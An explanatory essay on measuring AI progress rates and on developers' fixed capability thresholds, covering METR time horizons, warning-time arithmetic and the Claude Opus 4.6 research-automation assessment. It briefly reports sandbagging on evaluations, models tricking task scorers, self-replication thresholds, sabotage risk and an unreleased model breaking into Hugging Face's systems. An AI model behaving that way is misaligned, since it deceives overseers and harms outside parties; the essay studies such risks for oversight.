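# Rates of AI Progress and Fixed Red Lines as Warning Signals

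## Levels, rates and warning time: the basic ideas

Advanced AI developers and the governments that oversee them want warning before an AI system can do something very dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or running AI research without people. Red lines and trend tracking can both provide it. A red line is a stated level of capability that triggers a set response once a model crosses it. Trend tracking measures capability repeatedly on one scale to show how fast it is rising. Company safety frameworks, the documents in which developers promise precautions in advance, rely mostly on red lines. The speed of progress is itself a useful warning largely because AI systems now help build their successors.

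### Level, rate and acceleration

One example is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, counted in the time a skilled person needs. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, the METR researcher David Rein put the level at about two hours for the best models of that moment. He put the rate at one doubling about every seven months over five or six years. He also described, with heavy hedging, a hint of acceleration, since a doubling time of four months better fitted the models from 2024 onwards.

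When a quantity grows by multiplying, it helps to measure its rate in doublings per year, which is twelve divided by the doubling time in months. A seven-month doubling time gives a rate of about 1.7, and a four-month doubling time gives a rate of 3. Acceleration is a change in this rate. By this measure, steady doubling has a constant rate and no acceleration, even though a plot of hours against years curves steeply upward. Growth is superexponential if its doubling time keeps shrinking.

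To compare the levels of two models, we only need a scale that puts them in the right order. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that measuring a rate also requires a scale with equal steps, so that one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, and that no existing measure of AI capability has them. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but hardly 50% better. Lewis points out that if equal hours of time horizon meant equal amounts of capability, the step from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the AI progress before it.

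The objection is strong against claims about how fast "capability" grows. It is weaker against a forecast of when one measured quantity will reach a stated value, because rescaling the axis does not change the date when it gets there. But the choice of scale can still make the extrapolation badly wrong. Suppose a horizon goes from two hours to four in six months. If it keeps doubling every six months, it will reach 40 hours in another 20 months, but if it keeps adding two hours every six months, it will take nine years. Two measurements are not enough to tell which to expect, and it takes a long run of data to show that one is more likely.

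### Takeoff and AI research automation

Takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise very fast, usually because AI speeds up its own development. There has never been one agreed test for it. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) describes it as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. It repeats the speeds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in his book *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Ajeya Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that the classic definition is the time from AGI (roughly, AI that can do the intellectual work people do) to superintelligence. Cotra finds both of those points hard to pin down and would rather ask how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would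 happen in one calendar year.

The researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed entirely by rates of growth. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. In a slow takeoff, the four-year doubling serves as a warning because it comes first. AI Impacts searched economic history for exceptions and found two apparent ones, both before 3000 BC, when records are sparse. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected a slow takeoff for AI because he thought somebody would build a slightly worse version of any transformative system first.

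AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of developing better AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation can range from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that carry out every stage. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation, up to full automation.

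The rate of progress can change long before full automation. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical early coding tool that does 1% of the work of making a new AI, followed by systems that do 2%, 5% or 50%. If AI did its share instantly and people spread their effort over the rest, research would speed up by a factor of 1/(1 − share). At 1% the change would be too small to notice, but at 50% the pace would double, and at 95% it would be twenty times as fast. These are upper limits, because experiments also need computing power and time to run. Still, a red line set at full automation would not be crossed at any of these levels.

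METR (2026) raised this objection in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR replied that the argument left out substantial acceleration before full automation, though METR accepted the conclusion based on other evidence.

Once AI systems do AI research, what happens next depends on two opposing forces. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates them with a toy model in which one AI researcher, running on a fixed stock of computers, writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same computers can run two AI researchers. The second researcher speeds up the work, but the easy discoveries are made first, so the next doubling needs more papers.

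If the second doubling needs six papers, two researchers take three months. The next doubling needs 18 papers, which take four researchers four and a half months, so progress slows. If the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, the next takes a little over a month, and progress in the model becomes infinite at month eight. The dividing line between slowing and accelerating progress is a doubling that needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

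At month two, the fizzle and the explosion are at the same level, with two AI researchers each, so a test of what the systems can do would give the same results for both. They differ in how long the next doubling takes, which is why a feedback loop of this kind would first appear as a change in rate.

Faster AI progress does not necessarily mean that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. It linked the change to the rise of reasoning models, which work through problems step by step, and to more reinforcement learning, neither of which requires AI to do the research. Experts convened by Toner and colleagues in July 2025 could not agree on whether automation would accelerate progress or run into tasks that AI cannot do, and each camp could explain data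 that seemed to favour the other.

### Warning time

Warning time is the time between a usable signal and the arrival of the capability it warns about. In its simplest form:

*warning time = distance to the dangerous level ÷ rate of approach*

If the distance to a red line is measured in doublings, the warning time is the number of doublings left multiplied by the doubling time. Rein told the AXRP podcast that METR would become much more concerned at a time horizon of about 40 hours, a working week, because developers might then hand over whole weeks of research to AI. A time horizon of two hours is 4.3 doublings short of that, which gives 30 months of warning if each doubling takes seven months and 17 months if each takes four.

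The estimate was soon out of date. After the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Philip Fox reported in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the leading horizon was 12 hours, 1.7 doublings short of 40. Those doublings would take a year at the old pace, or six months at the 3.5-month doubling time that Fox read off the recent data. Fox warned that the 12-hour figure was noisy, and the 40-hour mark is only a heuristic. Rein had become less sure of that mark after a METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20% on average.

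The formula also shows why neither signal is enough alone. Without a known rate, a distance of 4.3 doublings could mean 17 months, 30 months or never. A doubling time of four months tells us how fast AI is progressing, but we also need a dangerous level to judge what that progress leads to and whether it matters. Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it. That is sound advice for dealing with noisy measurements, but policymakers can't get a date from the slope until they have decided which point on the curve is dangerous.

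Setting a threshold without a date can be useful. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, notes that commitments conditional on thresholds are compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress. Someone who expects a dangerous capability next year can make the same commitment as someone who expects it in 2050.

Not all of the warning time is available for use:

*usable warning time = warning time − (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)*

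Delays in detection alone can use up much of the warning time. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a set of tests meant to detect when an AI model passes danger level 5 on a scale of 10, with danger rising one level per period. All the numbers are illustrative. Sensitive tests detected the crossing half a period late on average. Tests a quarter as sensitive were one and a half periods late and missed almost one crossing in ten. When testing was sparser above level 6, the less sensitive tests missed 40% of crossings. When the line was moved up into the sparsely tested range, both sets missed more than 80%.

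A change of rate may be even harder to detect from outside. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the lack of real-time indicators of rapid capability gains as a gap in the field. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which progress accelerates enormously in secret inside companies until the resulting systems start to act in the world.

Working out the effects of a new technology and a sensible response to it already takes years, and Chan and colleagues see no guarantee that human institutions will speed up alongside AI. They acknowledge that faster progress might make people focus on the problem, but it might also push governments into hasty rules. If the response time stays the same while the warning time shrinks, the warning time can become shorter than the response time.

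### Four developers

Four hypothetical AI developers are approaching the same dangerous level of capability. Alder and Birch are both four doublings below it, but Alder's models double in capability every year and Birch's every three months. Cedar's and Dogwood's models both double every six months, but Cedar is six doublings below the dangerous level and Dogwood is one. The authorities need a year in all to detect a problem, decide on a response and carry it out.

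| Developer | Doublings to danger | Doubling time | Warning time | Left after a one-year response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 | 12 months | 4 years | 3 years |
| Birch | 4 | 3 months | 1 year | nothing |
| Cedar | 6 | 6 months | 3 years | 2 years |
| Dogwood | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months too late |

An inspector who tests today's models will find no difference between Alder and Birch. Only repeated measurement will show that Birch needs a response this week and Alder can wait three years. Cedar and Dogwood have growth curves with the same slope, so their trends can't distinguish them, but a single test of their current levels shows which one is the emergency.

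Even a regulator who wants to use only fixed red lines has to know something about rates of progress to place them. In the example, a line that leaves a full year to respond can sit one doubling below the dangerous level for Alder. For Birch it has to sit four doublings below, at a sixteenth of the dangerous level, which Birch has already reached. A single line for both developers would therefore give warning three years earlier than needed for Alder or too late for Birch.

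All of this assumes that the rates stay constant. If each of Birch's doublings took three quarters as long as the one before, as in the explosive version of the toy model, the warning time would shrink from a year to about eight months.

In practice, developers do not know how far they are from danger. For AI research automation, Toner and colleagues suggest tracking a series of increasingly hard tasks instead: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting research strategy. Evidence about the hardest tasks may appear only shortly before full automation, so they propose measuring how long AI takes to progress from each task to the next. This gives a rough rate of progress and some idea of when AI will reach the last task.

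### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm is a signal that goes off when the danger is not near. A missed alarm is a danger that arrives with no signal, or with one that comes too late to use.

When a false alarm prompts a response, people lose the benefits that the response holds back. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* lists faster economic growth, new technologies and novel cures for diseases among the benefits that a decision to slow AI down would put at risk. False alarms also reduce trust, so people take the next alarm less seriously. Missed alarms leave people unprepared for the capability and may also lead to poor policy. The Institute for Progress worries about a backlash that ends in badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

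A change in the rate of progress may be especially easy to miss. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* compares it to a car passing at 300 miles per hour instead of 200, which a bystander perhaps couldn't tell apart even though the difference is huge to anyone inside. Since AI already improves faster than most people can follow, the public and policymakers might not notice the early stages of a dramatic acceleration.

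If a false alarm does harm F, a missed alarm does harm M, and a timely alarm prevents the harm, then an alarm is worth raising once the probability of danger exceeds F/(F + M). This threshold is 10% for someone who thinks a missed alarm is nine times as harmful as a false one, and 50% for someone who thinks the two are equally harmful. Much of the disagreement over AI warnings is probably about the size of M, even where it appears to be about data.

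Lowering a red line reduces missed alarms but adds false ones. With a rate, the choice is mostly how long to wait before raising the alarm. A few strong releases in a row can look like an acceleration, and more data will usually expose the mistake, but every three months spent collecting it uses up one of Birch's four doublings. Even a prompt and correct alarm may not lead to a response. Bova and colleagues include motivated reasoning among the barriers to effective testing, describing how developers facing a deadline dismiss the first warnings as false positives and then work to justify the dismissal.

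## Fixed capability thresholds: how a red line is drawn and tested

Most red lines for AI are in the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of these frameworks, including those of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic (2026) calls its commitments "if-then": if a model can do something dangerous, the company must have certain protections in place. Some laws set the line at an amount of training compute instead, because compute is easier to measure than capability.

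To draw a red line, a developer describes a dangerous capability, picks a test to stand in for it, leaves a safety margin between the test and the danger, and promises a response. Much of the trouble since 2023 has come from the tests and the margins, although the description usually gets the most attention.

### Three versions of the same line

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for AI research automation. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause.

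OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and the more dangerous Critical. For self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on improving AI, at about the same cost.

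| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Replacing the whole research staff | Fully automated AI research (Critical) | Replacing any team that improves AI |
| Test | No fixed list; a risk report every three to six months weighs the evidence | Quick automated tests, with periodic deeper checks | "Early warning evaluations", plus evidence from the company's own research |
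| Margin | No stated size | The lower threshold, High | An "alert threshold" below the line |
| Response | Monitoring of all critical AI development, alignment checks, outside review | A halt to development until adequate safeguards exist | Very strong security, and a safety case before release or risky internal use |

All three companies test for smaller abilities and reason from the results, because if they waited to see whether a model could actually replace their research staff, the danger would already have arrived. Google DeepMind also looks at how much AI is speeding up its own research. It argues that its own experience is a fair guide because no outside group is likely to try harder than Google to automate AI research. It doesn't extend this argument to weapons or hacking, where outsiders may well work harder to draw out a model's abilities than the company's testers did.

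The margin has to cover errors in the tests and any progress made before the next test. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert thresholds.

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic wanted a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous one, measured in effective compute (training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency). Its current policy uses ninefold growth a year as an example of a baseline. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts just under ten months, and at twice the pace, just under five.

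Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed. It replaced the number with informal estimates of how further progress would affect test results. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

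A margin on a test score can disappear even faster. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI responded by planning for each new model as though it could reach High. This is probably the most sensible response when the margin might be gone by the next release, but it means OpenAI no longer uses the test to decide when to prepare.

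### Ruling out

Developers mostly use their tests to show that a model is not dangerous, by giving it a task easier than the dangerous one and finding that it fails. Suppose that any model able to run an AI research programme could also fix a hard bug in unfamiliar software. Then a model that can't fix the bug can't run the programme, and developers don't have to test it on the programme itself.

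A model that fixes the bug may still be very bad at research, so a pass means only that this test can no longer rule anything out and the developer needs a harder one.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several ways to test a model against a threshold. A developer can show that a new model is weaker than one it has already judged safe. It can also look for a bottleneck, such as the laboratory skills a novice would need to make a biological weapon, and show that the model doesn't remove it. If no bottleneck is left, the developer can simulate much of the threat from end to end, with and without the model, and measure the difference.

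All of these tests assume that a model fails because it lacks the capability. But a model may also refuse to answer, underperform on purpose (known as sandbagging), or do badly because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions. Anthropic's review of its first year found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the effect was probably small, but this kind of error always makes a model look safer than it is.

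A biology trial in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows a careful approach to ruling out a dangerous capability. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards off scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. That was below Anthropic's red line of 2.8 times, but the 63% had a margin of error of 13 points, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 3 even if the 25% was exact.

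Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the stronger protections anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. It kept the weaker protections for Claude Sonnet 4, which had a ratio of 1.7. With Opus 4, the company treated doubt about whether the model had crossed the line as a reason to act as if it had, which is what makes ruling out danger a cautious method. The same tests give much less protection if a developer waits for proof that a model is dangerous before acting.

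### Claude Opus 4.6 and the research threshold

In March 2025 Anthropic set a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write a case identifying the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it needed to show that the model was below this threshold.

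The automated tests were little help. These results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, and from the February risk report:

| Task | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 300 times | 427 times |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 4 times | 34 times |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 points | about 21 points |
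| Small AI research projects | 0.6 | 0.613 |
| Hard software problems | half of 45 | 21.24 of 45 |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests | 90% | 66% |

The thresholds differ in difficulty. Anthropic equated the robot threshold with four hours of expert work, and the thresholds for low-level code and the compiler with 40 hours. The person who designed the tests set the 0.6 threshold for research projects by judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, which hardly proves that it equals a junior researcher, but means this test can't be used to show that it doesn't.

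The result for low-level code also depended heavily on the software around the model. Anthropic got a 427-fold speedup with an experimental setup that more than doubled the performance of its standard one, so the same model fell below the 300-fold threshold with the standard setup. An outsider with an even better setup might have scored higher on the other tests too, including the two that the model failed.

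Most of the tests were close to saturation, the point at which they stop distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the last five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

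The staff gave specific reasons for doubt, saying that the model could not manage a week of loosely defined work by itself and lacked the knowledge of the company it would need to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Such a wide range suggests that they were doing very different work, mostly guessing, or both.

Anthropic acknowledged that its case for placing Claude Opus 4.6 below the line had become weak. It described a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult" and expected models to cross the line in the near future. To avoid relying only on judgments that were "more subjective than we would like", it also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. This covered much of what Anthropic would have been required to do if the model had crossed the line.

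The February risk report then used the same evidence to argue that a model that can't replace a junior researcher is far from able to automate all of Anthropic's research, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. The structure of this argument is sound, because replacing a junior researcher is easier than automating all research, which is the dangerous capability. But the conclusion depended on how well the survey had shown that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher.

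### METR's review

In May 2026, METR published two versions of its assessment, one covering the report as Anthropic had written it and the other taking account of corrections that METR expected. The second, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this".

The survey's most damaging problem is its answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. To rule something out, a company has to show that it is very improbable, which a question with a 50% cut-off can't do however many people answer it. METR recommended adding an option such as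 "less than 1%", or letting people write in any number.

METR also thought the wording might have pushed people towards low answers. Staff were told at the start of the survey that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But if five people overstated the risk because they misunderstood the question, some of the eleven Anthropic didn't follow up with may have understated it for the same reason.

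One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR's first version listed this as a significant issue. More generally, METR's own trials with programmers had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work, or what a model they have barely used could do with better tools.

Even a perfect survey would not have resolved METR's objection that research can accelerate dramatically before full automation. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse all the results, while people still choose the overall direction.

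Anthropic's report included some evidence about the speed of progress. The company tracked how much more computing power an old model would have needed to match a new one. Its best estimate, made with low confidence, was that progress had been fairly steady for about a year. METR wanted more such evidence, including measurements of algorithmic efficiency over time and of spending on the inputs to AI research, because these can change before automation is complete.

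METR based its judgment that the risk was very low largely on evidence from outside the report. It had its own test results, and the public had used Claude Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. This is good evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, but it is flawed as a warning system because a company can't use months of public experience with a model to decide whether to release it.

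### How the lines have held up

The main argument for fixed lines is that they let a company commit to what it will do about a dangerous model before it has one to sell. When the model arrives, the company's duty is clear, and outsiders can check whether the company has fulfilled it. A trend by itself has none of these advantages, because nobody has promised to act when progress speeds up.

OpenAI's framework contains about the clearest duty in any of the three. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The duty got its first serious test in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level of hacking ability for Astra, a model it was still developing. It tightened security and monitoring, and paused the activities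 with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Another unreleased OpenAI model had meanwhile broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so it is hard to say how much the red line contributed to these delays.

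OpenAI's response was substantial, and the company said its new security standards had brought great cost and delay. But the response did not fully halt development, since some training of Astra continued under the stricter rules. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether a model that "may" have reached Critical counts as having reached it, and on whether the new controls were the missing safeguards. The promise was not clear enough to settle either question. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to Critical.

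The claim that companies set their lines in advance is less well supported. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint that only triggers more testing and preparation, because it had come to believe that the level of ability it first considered did not require the stronger safeguards. In the same revision it stopped specifying tests in advance, because its best tests changed too often and old ones might miss new risks or be too strict.

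Some revisions tightened the rules. Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in that October 2024 version, and Google DeepMind added a set of lower "tracked" levels in April 2026 to catch significant risks that appear before its critical ones. Other revisions loosened the rules. OpenAI had earlier said it would release nothing above "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that it might now release even a "critical" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

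The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic completely rewrote its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. It now promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures and it needs to catch up with them. Anthropic argues that the risk depends on every developer, and that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

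This is a serious argument about what a company should promise to do at a line, but a much weaker one for moving the line, which Anthropic also did. Two weeks earlier, the company had written that it was becoming hard to rule out the entry-level researcher threshold with confidence. The new policy has no such threshold, and its line for research automation is at the work of large, top-tier teams. Anthropic's regular risk reports now cover sabotage whether or not a model has crossed any threshold, so the main duty attached to the old line remains in another form, but the early warning is gone. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds with lighter duties.

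A developer can reword a threshold in good faith. The people who wrote the first thresholds knew less about AI risk than those revising them later, and a company that kept a badly drawn threshold would waste effort on the wrong dangers. But a developer learns most about a threshold as its models approach it, which is also when keeping it starts to cost money. An outsider who sees only the new wording can't easily tell whether new knowledge or cost led to the change.

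Outside checking has worked when companies allowed it. METR found the miscounted answer, and Anthropic agreed to make corrections. But METR needed unpublished documents to find the error, including the survey questions. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication during this trial of the process, though it did not, and it redacted nothing. Anthropic's current policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the research automation threshold and the public version omits important information. Its oversight trust can also request a review at any time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 risk report, and he thought it should at least do so for the next report.

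## Time horizons: how the doubling time is measured and how far it can be trusted

Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 staff when its tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of research ability. METR's time horizon uses firmer data from timed human work and thousands of recorded runs by AI models. It is also the best-known evidence that AI progress has sped up. METR's published doubling time fell from seven months in March 2025 to about 3.6 months in November 2026.

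### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to completing a project that would take a person more than a day of solid work. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen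 and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, puts the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate.

The model then attempts each task six times, with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Reviewers check for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR fits a curve to the results:

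*log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*. A better model has a higher α, and β describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the task length at which log₂(*t*) equals α/β.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per month, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method does not build exponential growth into the results.

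### A small example

Suppose a model succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. (This corresponds to a β of about 0.69.)

| Task length for a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

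The model's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Both numbers come from the same two-parameter curve, so METR (2026) cautioned in January that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement. A model's 80% horizon can even fall when it gets better at very hard tasks, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

Suppose three leading models come out six months apart, with horizons of one, three and eight hours. Those horizons are 0, 1.6 and 3 doublings above one hour. The best-fitting straight line rises by three doublings in twelve months, so the doubling time is four months.

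An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the doubling time, but one that grows with the length of the task can change it a lot. If everyone METR timed had worked twice as fast as a typical professional, the true horizons would be two, six and sixteen hours, and the doubling time would still be four months. But if the error affected only the longest tasks, so that only the last horizon was wrong and should have been sixteen hours, the horizon would double four times over the same period and the doubling time would be three months.

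### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. There were already hints of a faster recent trend, but *METR Time Horizons* (2026) notes that these hints rested on six data points. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

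The first big revision was METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling times depended on the set of tasks and even more on the starting date:

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | New 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
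| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row matches partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old horizons in both columns. In the other two rows, the new tasks made the trend steeper. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR had also changed its testing software, but found that this explained only a small part of the changes. It thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty and so had a slightly different trend.

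METR's new estimate of the doubling time, 131 days, is a fifth shorter than the old one and just inside the old margin of error of 129 to 211 days. This is only limited reassurance, because the margin describes how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept most of its old ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyses the data from individual runs, counts 155 tasks common to both sets.

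METR made a smaller correction in March, when it fixed a mistake in its use of regularisation, a technique that limits extreme values when fitting a curve. The fix cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR (2026) reported a smaller effect on earlier models, so this correction made the trend line less steep, the opposite of the larger correction's effect. In the example, cutting the last horizon from 8 hours to 6.4 would lengthen the doubling time from 4 months to about 4.5.

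*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published for METR in November, gives the latest estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months (about 110 days). That is longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024, and almost the same as the 109 days on its original tasks. Most of the drop from seven months was already present in January when models from before 2024 were excluded, so someone who sees only the headline figures could wrongly conclude that progress accelerated throughout 2026.

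Horizons grow tenfold in a year if they double every 3.6 months, and a little over threefold if they double every seven months. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* had calculated the same tenfold rate and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer expand so quickly. The November estimate shows no sign of a return to the old pace.

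METR also added longer and harder tasks in November, on which the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours where answers could be checked. This figure is not directly comparable with the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, before it added those tasks. Comparing them would give 1.2 doublings in nine months, or 7.7 months per doubling, which would suggest that progress had slowed by half just as METR reported that it was fast.

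The two numbers probably don't belong on the same trend line, because they come from different tasks. The February figure was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Starting from 5.3 hours, the same calculation gives a doubling time of 3.8 months.

### Errors in the human times

METR treats the length of each task as a known number, though it may be an average of a few people's times or somebody's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much this matters by including the uncertainty in the human times when calculating the horizons and the doubling time.

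The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which for an estimate of 3.6 months would be a range of roughly 3.2 to 4 months. The horizons were much less stable. If METR's people were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a two-hour horizon could really be 52 minutes or four and a half hours.

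METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages. Somebody who gave up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to finish, so counting only the successes makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that taking the failures into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its task times are probably too long compared with ordinary work, because its contractors are new to the project, while an employee would already know it.

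ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the doubling time. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need, and the newest models, which are the ones that succeed at long tasks, have longer horizons than METR reports. The true doubling time would then be shorter than the published one, as in the example where only the last horizon was wrong. To settle this, METR would have to release data on who did which task.

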